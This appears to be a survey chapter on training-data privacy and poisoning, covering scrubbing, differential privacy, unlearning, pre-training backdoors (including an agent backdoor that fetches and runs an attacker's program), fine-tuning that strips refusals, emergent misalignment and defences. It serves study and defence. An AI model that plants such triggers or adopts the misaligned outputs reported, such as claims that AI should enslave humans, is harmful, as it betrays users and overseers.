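Scrubbing removes or replaces individual private details in the text. Software can find email addresses, phone numbers and card numbers with regular expressions, which are search patterns that match a format. Names and home addresses have no fixed format, so developers usually need a model trained to recognise them from context. They can then delete the detail, replace it with a placeholder such as "EMAIL", or substitute an invented one. A placeholder keeps the sentence readable and lets the model learn that an email address belongs there without learning whose it was.

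A format search misses an email address written as "jane dot smith at" followed by a company's name. Context models can miss unusual names and can wrongly mask the names of authors or politicians. Some text identifies a person without containing any obvious personal detail, such as a description of the only dentist in a small village. If a web corpus contains 100 million private email addresses, even a detector that finds 99% of them leaves a million behind. Removing all personal information isn't always desirable either, since a model built for hospital work may need to handle patients' details.

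Removing some people's details can also expose other people's. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, fine-tuned GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, on Wikipedia text to which they had added real email addresses. Each address appeared only once and came from the Enron corpus, a public collection of emails from a collapsed energy company. The team then prompted the model with 25,000 short pieces of web text and searched its output for the addresses.

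Researchers removed every address that had leaked and fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining data. The new model leaked addresses that the previous one had not. It took four rounds of retraining before the same prompts produced no new addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses also exposed new ones. Chance differences between training runs don't explain this, because models retrained without any removals revealed fewer different addresses.

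This probably happened because the newly exposed addresses were already close to leaking. They were about as predictable to the first model as the addresses it output, and removing those addresses seems to have been enough to expose the new ones. People who ask a developer to delete their data gain some protection, but the developer can't assume that everyone else is as safe as before.

Adding data had an even clearer effect. A model trained on all the addresses leaked 283 of them, while one trained on half leaked 57. The number extracted from the first tenth of the addresses also rose more than sevenfold when the training data included the rest.

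Borkar and colleagues also found that training on one person's address could make the model reveal another person's, which it had seen earlier but not yet leaked. The cause was usually shared text, such as a first name. When they removed later training text that overlapped with 177 addresses exposed this way, all but 10 stopped leaking. A privacy test that covers only the newest data would miss these leaks, so developers need to retest for older data after each round of training.

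The experiments used text with a high density of email addresses, so the effects could be weaker in an ordinary web corpus. They also tested only email addresses. Names, medical details and street addresses have less regular patterns and may behave differently.

### Differential privacy

Deduplication and scrubbing work only on text that software can identify as copied or personal. Differential privacy limits how much the model can learn from any one record, whatever the record contains.

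Suppose that two datasets, D and D′, are identical except for one record. Training involves random choices, so a training procedure M could produce many different models from either dataset. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceeding that limit. Lower values give stronger privacy. If both were zero, no record could affect the result, so the model couldn't learn anything.

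For ε = 2, the factor e<sup>ε</sup> is about 7.4. If an attacker initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a record was in the training data, studying the model can raise that estimate to at most 88%, ignoring δ. This limit covers the worst case, in which the attacker already knows every other record. Real attackers usually know much less and would learn less.

The standard way to train a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD, a modified version of ordinary training:

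1. The software picks a random batch of records and calculates a separate gradient for each one.
2. It shortens, or "clips", any gradient longer than a set limit C, so that no record has an unusually large influence.
3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to C, and uses the average to update the model.
4. It tracks how much of the privacy budget each update uses, so that the whole run stays within the chosen ε and δ.

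If g<sub>i</sub> is the gradient for record i and B is the number of records in the batch, the average in step 3 is

(1 ÷ B) × [Σ g<sub>i</sub> × min(1, C ÷ ‖g<sub>i</sub>‖) + noise].

The amount of noise doesn't depend on the batch size B, so the noise is less disruptive in a larger batch, but large batches make private training require more computation. The cap on each record's influence also applies to planted text, so it gives some protection against poisoning.

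### VaultGemma

Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a model with 1 billion parameters. According to *VaultGemma* (2025), it was the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google doesn't appear to have released a successor in 2026.

The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. Training took 100,000 updates, each using about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. That comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four times the size of the dataset. Each sequence had about a 1 in 25,000 chance of being in a given batch. This uncertainty makes it harder to trace its influence and helps keep ε low.

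The guarantee applies only to individual sequences, not to people. Google made the sequences by joining short documents and splitting long ones, so a long medical file could be spread over several sequences. Sampling could also include the same document up to seven times, and each repeated sequence counts separately under the guarantee.

By the standard rule for groups of records, seven copies of a sequence raise the limit from ε = 2 to ε = 14. The factor e<sup>ε</sup> is then about 1.2 million, which provides almost no formal protection. The actual leakage could still be small, since this is only an upper limit. But ε = 2 gives no useful guarantee to a person whose address appears on hundreds of pages, so removing repeated details remains important even with differential privacy.

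VaultGemma performed much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary Google model of similar size.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

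The comparison with Gemma 3 slightly overstates how much private training hurts performance, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 data and training recipe. Google describes VaultGemma as performing about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier, although GPT-2 did clearly better on HellaSwag. VaultGemma trailed Gemma 3 most in general knowledge. This makes sense, because a method that keeps a model from learning an address found in only a few records also makes it harder to learn an obscure fact.

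To test memorisation, the team took about a million training samples, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. VaultGemma didn't reproduce any of them, even approximately, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced some. This is encouraging, but the test used only one kind of prompt. Unlike any test, the mathematical guarantee also covers attacks that nobody has tried yet.

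### Private fine-tuning and federated training

Using DP-SGD only for fine-tuning takes less compute. A hospital could start with a public model and fine-tune it privately on patients' records. This makes sense if all the sensitive material is in the fine-tuning data, but it doesn't protect private information that the model learned in pre-training. Google's team warns that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Borkar and colleagues add to this concern by showing that even ordinary fine-tuning can bring out details that a model learned earlier.

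In federated training, the text stays on people's phones or in separate institutions. Each participant trains a copy of the model and sends back only the changes to its parameters, which a central server combines. These changes can still carry private information, and the combined model can still memorise it. Developers can limit this by adding differential privacy, and they can treat everything from one participant as a single record. The guarantee then covers all of that participant's text, which is closer to what most people would expect privacy to mean than a guarantee for 1,024 tokens.

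Federated training also makes data harder to inspect, because the server never receives the text and so can't filter it. Wang and colleagues list federated training among the fine-tuning methods that attackers can poison.

### Erasing data after training

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A developer can delete a document from a dataset fairly easily, but a model already trained on it may still reproduce it.

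How this right applies to a trained model depends partly on whether the model contains the data. In a copyright case, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a German court found that text memorised in a model's parameters can be an infringing copy. The ruling was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues wrote about it. The VaultGemma team says only that a model can sometimes generate its training data, and avoids saying that the model contains a copy of it. If courts applied the German court's reasoning to personal data, deleting the original document might not be enough to satisfy the right.

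The most reliable remedy is to remove the private data and retrain the model. Borkar and colleagues call this the current gold standard, though their own experiments show that it can expose other people's private information. Retraining is also too expensive to repeat for every request, so they expect developers to process requests in batches. Someone who asks for erasure just after a new model comes out could wait a long time.

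Marin makes it easier to keep erased data out of later models. It downloads datasets from their original publishers for each new setup instead of distributing its own copies, so material that a publisher has taken down disappears from Marin's future training data. Held accepts that this makes old training runs impossible to reproduce exactly. Removing the material doesn't change models that Marin has already trained.

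Unlearning, which suppresses the data in a finished model, takes much less computation than retraining from scratch, but the evidence that it lasts is poor. Attackers quickly reversed it in the experiments on dangerous knowledge. Those experiments targeted whole subjects rather than one person's details, but the problem is similar because a model can stop producing information in normal use and still retain much of it.

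Personal details may also reappear in a model's output without an attack. Borkar and colleagues found that models sometimes stopped outputting an email address as training went on, then started again after training on text that contained part of it. The models had forgotten these addresses without deliberate removal, and the team didn't test unlearning methods that avoid full retraining. A developer who used such a method would still have reason to check for the removed details after every later round of fine-tuning.

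Unlearning can also create privacy risks. Borkar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which unlearning made membership inference more successful, in some cases against people whose data remained in the training set. One possible reason is that an attacker with access to the model from before and after unlearning can compare the two versions.

A person who asks for erasure also has little way of knowing whether it worked, because a model that doesn't reproduce their details in response to one set of prompts might still do so with another. Chen and colleagues list verifiable forgetting among the problems researchers still need to solve.

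## Poisoned documents in pre-training corpora

A model can learn from text that makes up a tiny part of its training data. This puts private details at risk. It also means that an attacker who publishes a few hundred suitable pages on the web may be able to plant a behaviour in a model without access to the company that trains it.

### Who can plant text

An attacker can put text where a crawler may collect it by publishing a website, editing Wikipedia or commenting on someone else's page. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the model's architecture or how it splits text into tokens, and no influence over the order of the training documents or any later training. The main obstacle is that the attacker can't be sure a crawler will collect the page or that the developer's filters will keep it.

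Some opponents of AI are already trying to poison training data. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, studied three tools used against AI companies' web crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, supplies text and code with deliberate errors, and the other two trap crawlers in endless mazes of generated pages. The team found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl and one page in the cleaned-up corpus FineWeb. There is no evidence that these documents have changed a model's behaviour. They are probably less dangerous than the same number of documents from someone planting a backdoor, because they don't all teach the same thing.

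Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach the training data. They multiplied three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering).

Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had comments. The team then replaced real comments with planted ones in stored copies of pages, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the software that Ai2 used for Olmo 3. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and the filters kept 5.5% of the pages that still contained one. Multiplying the three rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives the estimated share of all pages that could carry a planted comment through extraction and filtering, about 0.13%.

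That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's data. At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the corpus. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would post closer to 6,000 comments. The real number could be much higher, since many sites block automated comments and other developers may filter more strictly. The same analysis ruled out advertisements because the crawler's stored copy of a page doesn't include their text.

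### Early demonstrations

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed that outsiders could alter well-known datasets. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the images. If a site's owner lets its domain name lapse, someone else can buy it and supply different images to everyone who downloads the dataset afterwards. The team calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images.

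Wikipedia has a different weakness because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. A malicious edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if a volunteer soon reverts it. Carlini and colleagues conservatively estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of English Wikipedia this way, though editing limits and bans would reduce the figure. They altered nothing themselves and found no sign that anyone had exploited lapsed domains in the two datasets they searched.

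Zhang, Rando and colleagues tested whether planted text would still affect a model after it had become a chatbot. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then fine-tuned them with supervised and preference training on clean data. A trigger set off three of the planted behaviours, which were writing gibberish, repeating the text of the prompt, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for a particular product or a false fact, had no trigger.

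All of these attacks survived the later training except the backdoor for compliance with harmful requests, and even its trigger often made the model's answers incoherent. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

The team thought an attacker could realistically control 0.1% of the corpus. Wikipedia made up 4.3% of the data for Ai2's original OLMo models, so altering 6.5% of it would affect nearly 0.3% of the total. In Olmo 3, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of documents, so the same edits would affect about 0.004%. Larger corpora would also be harder to poison if an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. In a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.001% is 1 million tokens, but in Olmo 3's pre-training mix it is 59 million.

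### A near-constant number of documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents mattered more than their share of the corpus. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each corpus contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

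The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000. Their share of the largest corpus was

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00016%,

or about one token in 620,000. For the 600-million-parameter model with the standard amount of data for its size, the share was 0.0035%, more than 20 times as large, and the result was much the same. A likely explanation is that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater amount of clean text.

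The team measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. If a model gives the n tokens of a text the probabilities p<sub>1</sub> to p<sub>n</sub>, the perplexity is

exp(−(1 ÷ n) × Σ ln p<sub>i</sub>).

A perplexity of 50 means that each token was, on average, as hard to predict as a choice between 50 equally likely options. Souly and colleagues compared the perplexity of each model's output with and without the trigger, and treated an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training.

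They also resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a halfway point and used poisoned examples to make it switch from English to German. Success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen, even when their share of the data varied from 0.1% to 5%.

This is strong evidence for two simple behaviours at these sizes, but it is less certain that the result holds for the largest models. Olmo 3's pre-training mix is 23 times as large as the largest corpus in the experiment, and 250 documents would be about one in 15 million of its documents. The number of poisoned documents is also not the natural measure for every kind of damage. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) examines how poison lowers a model's general quality, and its experiments vary the share of poisoned tokens.

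### A backdoor in an agent

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Xinyan Hu and colleagues planted a more dangerous behaviour, which was to issue a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and runs it. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, through training that included supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning.

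The team tested two triggers. One was a company's name in a file path, which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The other was an unusual string of symbols that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table gives the share of prompts or attempts in which the agent produced the planted command after all the clean training.

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rarer trigger, at least once in 32 attempts |
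|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% |

Counting 32 attempts makes sense for an attacker who needs only one success among many users, but the single-attempt figure better reflects the danger of any one request. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, the share of prompts with at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)<sup>32</sup>. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this formula gives 97.5%, but the measured share was 51.9%, so the successes must have been concentrated in certain prompts or training runs. The three runs at that size ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so the averages are rough.

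Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. When the team removed the trigger from the prompts, the agents produced the command in at most 0.06% of replies. Clean models never produced it, even with the trigger.

Clean training also made the behaviour easier to see. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's average rate of the behaviour over 32 attempts rose from 30.2% after pre-training to 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the model hadn't learned the format agents use to receive requests and issue commands. Testing only the base model could therefore greatly understate the danger.

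### Why 250 documents were enough in only one study

Hu and colleagues also tried 250 poisoned documents in five training runs, and none of the resulting agents produced the command. With 2,500 documents and the rarer trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced it in 0.07% of single attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts. The 1.4% comes from one run. Another run with 50,000 documents reached only 0.8%, while a 1.7-billion-parameter model with the same number reached 20.8%. A small amount of poison can therefore have some effect, but the 1.4% is not a precise estimate of its size.

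These results are compatible with those of Souly and colleagues because the planted behaviours were very different. Almost any random output after the trigger counts as gibberish, but the agent has to recognise the trigger in a longer request and then write a working command containing one particular web address.

Souly and colleagues tested their models for gibberish right after pre-training, whereas the other team tested its agents after three more stages of clean training. Average perplexity, which the first team used to measure gibberish, can rise even when an attack only partly succeeds, but the second team counted an agent's reply as a success only if it contained the whole command.

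The length of the documents matters too. The 2,500 documents made up 0.0005% of 100 billion tokens, which is about 500,000 tokens in total, or 200 per document. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents had a similar total of 420,000 tokens, but they reliably produced gibberish, while the 2,500 documents rarely produced the command.

An experiment on fine-tuning supports the idea that actions take more poisoned examples to plant. In *SilentCall* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model never learned to make a hidden tool call from fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but the call became common with about 1,000 or more. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data. It is unclear whether this also holds for agents poisoned in pre-training, because Hu and colleagues used the same 100 billion tokens for every model size in their main experiments. The figure of 250 so far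 applies only to attacks that produce gibberish, so developers shouldn't treat it as the minimum for every attack or assume that harder attacks are impractical.

### Checking sources and snapshots

Developers can look for poison before, during or after training, but few of the defences have faced realistic tests on pre-training poison.

| Defence | What it could catch | Evidence at the pre-training stage |
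|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Items that changed after collection | Real image datasets, but not web crawls |
| Random or delayed snapshots | Short-lived vandalism | Estimates from Wikipedia's edit history |
| Quality filters and deduplication | Badly formatted text and close copies | Tests on Common Crawl pages |
| Perplexity and loss filters | Gibberish and odd strings | None found; tests on fine-tuning data only |
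| Clustering | Groups of similar documents | None found |
| Trigger searches | Fixed triggers that a model has memorised | Tests on trained models, up to 14 billion parameters |
| Clean later training | Behaviours that the training contradicts | Tests on models up to 7 billion parameters |

If a dataset's makers publish a hash, or digital fingerprint, for every item, download software can reject anything that has changed. This blocks attacks through expired domains, and six of the ten datasets that Carlini and colleagues examined adopted it. Hash checks can also discard a lot of good data. In one older dataset, a strict check would have rejected 62% of the 2.9 million images still online because sites had changed them, for instance by resizing them.

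Wikipedia could protect its snapshots by copying articles in random order, so that an attacker couldn't time an edit precisely. Volunteers take an average of 2.5 hours to detect vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 1 − 2.5 ÷ 24, or 90%, of articles. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that this would raise the share of vandalism corrected from 50% to 90%. Subtle falsehoods could still survive, as could malicious edits in languages with few moderators.

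A hash can confirm that a developer's copy of Common Crawl matches the original crawl, but it can't show that the crawled pages were free of poisoned text, and there is no trusted version of the web to compare them with. Graf and colleagues suggest removing comments, giving less weight to pages that let anyone post, or comparing successive copies of a page to spot new material, but they didn't test these ideas. Removing comments would also discard a lot of legitimate discussion, and it wouldn't stop attackers who own the site.

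### Filtering poisoned text

The filters that developers already use mostly check a document's form. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found made-up facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain. Still, 93.6% of the samples passed the filters designed for StarCoder2, a coding model, compared with 95.0% of real code. Filters removed most of the pages from the crawler mazes, but a trivial formatting change raised the share that passed from 16.4% to 91.9%.

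Filters for ordinary web pages did little better in Graf and colleagues' test, keeping 5.5% of the pages with planted comments and 7.2% of the same kind of pages with their original comments. Deduplication made no difference. Having a model rewrite the pages removed planted gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims survived.

A perplexity filter removes text that a small language model finds unusually hard to predict. It should catch crude gibberish but is much less useful against fluent text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested one on poisoned fine-tuning examples. With a threshold that wrongly flagged up to 5% of clean examples, the filter caught 2.8% of one kind of poison and none of another. The poisoned examples were easier to predict than the clean ones.

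Those error rates would make the filter unusable on a web corpus. With a 5% false positive rate, it would discard about 190 million harmless documents from Olmo 3's 3.87 billion. If the corpus contained 250 poisoned documents, the filter would catch about seven of them.

The same study tested removing the examples on which a partly trained model had the highest loss. The AUC was between 0 and 0.03, where guessing would give 0.5, because the poisoned examples almost always had lower loss than the clean ones. Removing examples with unusually low loss might work better, but the model had already trained on the poison twice by the time the loss was measured. In pre-training, such a filter would also remove harmless text that is easy to predict, such as software licences.

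Clustering groups similar documents so that a reviewer can look for suspicious groups. A 2018 version clustered the internal activations of small classifiers to separate poisoned examples from clean ones with the same label. Pre-training text has no such labels, and the web is full of harmless clusters, such as product pages from the same shop. An attacker could also make poisoned documents harder to group by varying their topic and style. Clustering may still work, but a developer can't rely on it without testing it on a real corpus.

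A filter can stop a poisoning attack without catching every poisoned document. Souly and colleagues' attack failed with 100 documents, so a filter that caught 150 out of 250 might have stopped it. But an attacker can plant more documents, and to let through fewer than 250, a filter would need recall above 90% if the attacker planted 2,500 and above 99% if the attacker planted 25,000.

### Searching a trained model for triggers

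A developer who can't find poisoned documents in the training data can look for signs of them in the model. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a Microsoft scanner called Trigger in the Haystack, which relies on memorisation, also a privacy weakness. The scanner tries to extract poisoned examples that the model has memorised, looks for strings that recur in them, and tests how those strings affect the model.

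The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed planted outputs and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. On a harder task, in which the trigger made models write insecure code, it found a working trigger in most of the six models. The scanner may miss triggers that depend on context. An ordinary trigger such as a company's name could be hard to recognise as suspicious because it has many legitimate uses.

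Side effects of poisoning may help reveal it. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for recovering triggers without a clean model for comparison, reports that some poisoned models behave oddly on tests of truthfulness and become easier to trick into giving harmful answers. These signs aren't reliable, since the poisoned agents' general benchmark scores hardly changed.

Researchers can also look for the planted behaviour in a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers detected it almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99) in deliberately backdoored models. Detection was harder in Gaperon-8B, whose developers planted a harmless trigger during pre-training that makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that classifiers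 still identified the text as English through most of the later layers. The signal for the switch travelled separately from the model's usual representation of language, so a detector looking for signs of French would have missed it in those layers.

### Training the behaviour away

Further training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, especially if the data contradicts the planted behaviour. After Souly and colleagues planted the switch to German, at least 1,700 more steps of ordinary pre-training slowly reduced its success rate. Fine-tuning on examples of German questions with English answers cut the rate almost to zero, but a developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have had no reason to write those examples.

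Safety training removed the harmful-compliance backdoor in the 2024 experiment but not the others, perhaps because it teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. None of the agents' clean training taught them to distrust the planted command. Preference training left the agents' success rates almost unchanged, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly in some cases.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. Graf and colleagues planted preferences for particular brands in models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the largest model's preference for the planted brand by 19 percentage points, but clean fine-tuning reduced the increase to 2.6 points, under 15% of its original size. The smallest model kept about 40% of its increase. In the agent experiments, however, larger models were more vulnerable after clean training. The behaviours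 were too different for either trend to predict what would happen in a frontier model.

More specialised training may work better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes targeted latent adversarial training, in which developers disturb a model's internal activity to provoke unwanted behaviour and then train the model to resist it. This removed backdoors more effectively in the models tested, even when the developers didn't know the trigger. The effect of mid-training is unknown, because Hu and colleagues left that stage out.

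Hu and colleagues consider checking an agent's commands before they run more practical, because their attack has to end in a command whatever the trigger is. Such checks could protect the user's computer, but they wouldn't help with a planted preference or a false fact, since neither involves a command to block.

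## Screening fine-tuning data

Developers can use a strong model to check every example in a fine-tuning dataset, which would cost far too much for a web crawl. This makes them much more likely to find bad data at this stage. But a few dozen examples can undo a model's safety training, and some examples that weaken it look harmless.

### Who can check what

A developer that collects its own instruction data can read all of it, test the model after each change, and retrain it without a suspicious source. Outsiders can repeat those checks only if the developer publishes the data, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3.

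With a fine-tuning service, a customer uploads examples, and the provider trains a copy of its model on them and hosts the result. *Surgery* treats the provider as wholly responsible for safety in this arrangement. The provider can read the upload, examine the model's internal activity and withdraw the model later, but it has to guess what the customer wants the model for. The customer sees only the model's answers. According to a policy brief from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, these services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones, because customers can change a model without access to its parameters.

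Many developers also download datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's parameters) from public sites such as Hugging Face. They can inspect a dataset, but this may not reveal its author's intentions. A checkpoint usually comes without its training data, so developers can examine only the model.

| Setting | Who can read the examples | Who can inspect the parameters | What is hard to know |
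|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own data | Developer | Developer | Which harmless-looking examples do damage |
| Customer's upload | Customer and provider | Provider | The customer's purpose |
| Public dataset | Anyone | Whoever trains on it | Who wrote the examples, and why |
| Public checkpoint | Usually only the publisher | Anyone | What the training data contained |

### How a few examples undo refusals

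*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng et al., 2023) showed that fine-tuning on only 10 to 100 harmful examples can undo a model's refusals. Fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets also weakened the models' safety training, though less severely. When the paper appeared, OpenAI already let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Meta had released its Llama models openly. The researchers told OpenAI about the results before publishing them.

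One likely reason is that refusing takes very little knowledge. Earlier research found that a single direction in a model's internal activity can control whether it refuses, so a few examples that all push the same way could have a large effect. Such fine-tuning makes a model stop refusing to use what it learned, but it can't supply facts that filtering kept out of pre-training.

Harmless examples can push in the same direction. Most instruction data consists of requests followed by helpful answers, and *DataShield* links the loss of safety to a "compliance direction" inside the model. The effect of one example is easy to approximate. If g<sub>x</sub> is the gradient for training example x, g<sub>h</sub> is the gradient for a harmful answer h, and η is the size of the training step, then training on x changes the loss on h by about

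−η × (g<sub>x</sub> · g<sub>h</sub>).

When the gradient of a training example points in a similar direction to the gradient of a harmful answer, training on the example lowers the loss on that answer and makes the model more likely to give it, even if the example is something harmless, such as a recipe.

Researchers disagree about how often fine-tuning on harmless data makes a model less safe in practice. An earlier study concluded that well-meaning users were unlikely to produce a harmful model by fine-tuning it for a specific task. *DataRx* (2026) challenges that conclusion after comparing how often harmful requests succeeded before and after such fine-tuning. Safety-trained models that Maini and colleagues fine-tuned on school mathematics also became much less safe. But those models were small, and the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models in *DataRx* date from 2024. The results are a good reason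 to retest any model after fine-tuning, but they don't show how much harmless data would weaken the safety of the newest commercial models.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning can also make a model behave badly in areas the training data did not cover. Researchers first reported this effect, called emergent misalignment, in February 2025. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and several later ones.

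Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. They also asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another copy of GPT-4o scored the answers for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent ones.

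The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original never did. Some answers claimed that AI should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

Training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns from the apparent intent behind an answer as well as its content. If so, a screen that checks only the answers can't distinguish the damaging dataset from the safe one, because the code in them is identical.

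Data other than flawed code can also cause misalignment. The team told a model to be "evil and misaligned" and had it continue number sequences, then removed that instruction from the data. The resulting 14,927 sequences often contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Fine-tuning on them caused some misalignment, mostly when the test questions had a similar format to the training data. Other researchers saw misalignment rates of up to 40% after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless recommendations about extreme sports. Models wrote at least part of the data in most of these studies, so it is less clear how often human mistakes would have the same effect.

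Emergent misalignment differs from the loss of refusals. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly misaligned. The two problems also seem to require different amounts of bad data. One team that Betley and colleagues cite found that broad misalignment appeared only when insecure code made up at least 75% of the examples. A few flawed programs in a large mixed dataset are therefore unlikely to cause it, at least in that set-up. A specialised dataset from a careless supplier is a more plausible source, since most of its examples could share the same fault.

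Stopping training early doesn't look like a solution. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, signs of misalignment appeared after about 40 training steps and kept growing while the model was still improving at its coding task.

### Moderating each example

The most obvious screen is to run a moderation model on every example and flag the harmful ones. This suits openly harmful data. A fine-tuning provider also has an advantage over someone filtering a web crawl, because it can reject an entire upload.

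Suppose that a moderation model catches 79% of harmful examples, the share of toxic web pages that GPT-4o found for Mendu and colleagues. If a customer uploads 100 harmful examples and the provider deletes only the flagged ones, about 21 remain, which is within the range that Qi and colleagues found sufficient. But if a flag leads the provider to review the whole upload, even ten harmful examples would escape notice only if the model missed all of them. The probability of that is

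0.21<sup>10</sup> ≈ 0.00000017,

or about one in six million. The real odds are worse because examples in the same upload tend to be alike, so a model that misses one may miss the others.

False alarms limit this approach. A moderation model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless examples would flag about 100 in a harmless upload of 10,000. The provider can't reject every upload with a flag, so it needs a threshold for the number of flags and a second check for doubtful cases. A hospital or a security company could easily exceed the threshold with legitimate data.

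Moderation is much weaker against the other kinds of damaging data. A list of numbers contains nothing objectionable. A tool that looks for security flaws might catch the insecure code, but it would also flag the version written for teaching, which did not cause that harm. Betley and colleagues warn that attacks through fine-tuning services may be harder to identify because the training data need not include every harmful behaviour that a provider wants to prevent.

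Many developers also score examples for quality, but these scores measure clear writing and useful content, not safety. In *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that selecting by quality removes many openly harmful examples but keeps some that still weaken safety. Developers can screen for harm separately, then use quality scores to choose which of the safe examples to train on.

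### Comparing examples inside the model

Some newer screens assess a training example by its effect on the model instead of its content. A gradient-based screen compares each example's gradient with the gradients for known harmful answers. The examples whose gradients match most closely are the most suspicious, whatever their subject.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) tested screening on emergent misalignment. Its method, SimpleLoRIF, separated insecure-code examples from closely matched secure ones with an AUC of up to 0.865, where guessing would give 0.5, although the harmful answers used for comparison had nothing to do with code. Even this best result is not accurate enough to trust for individual examples.

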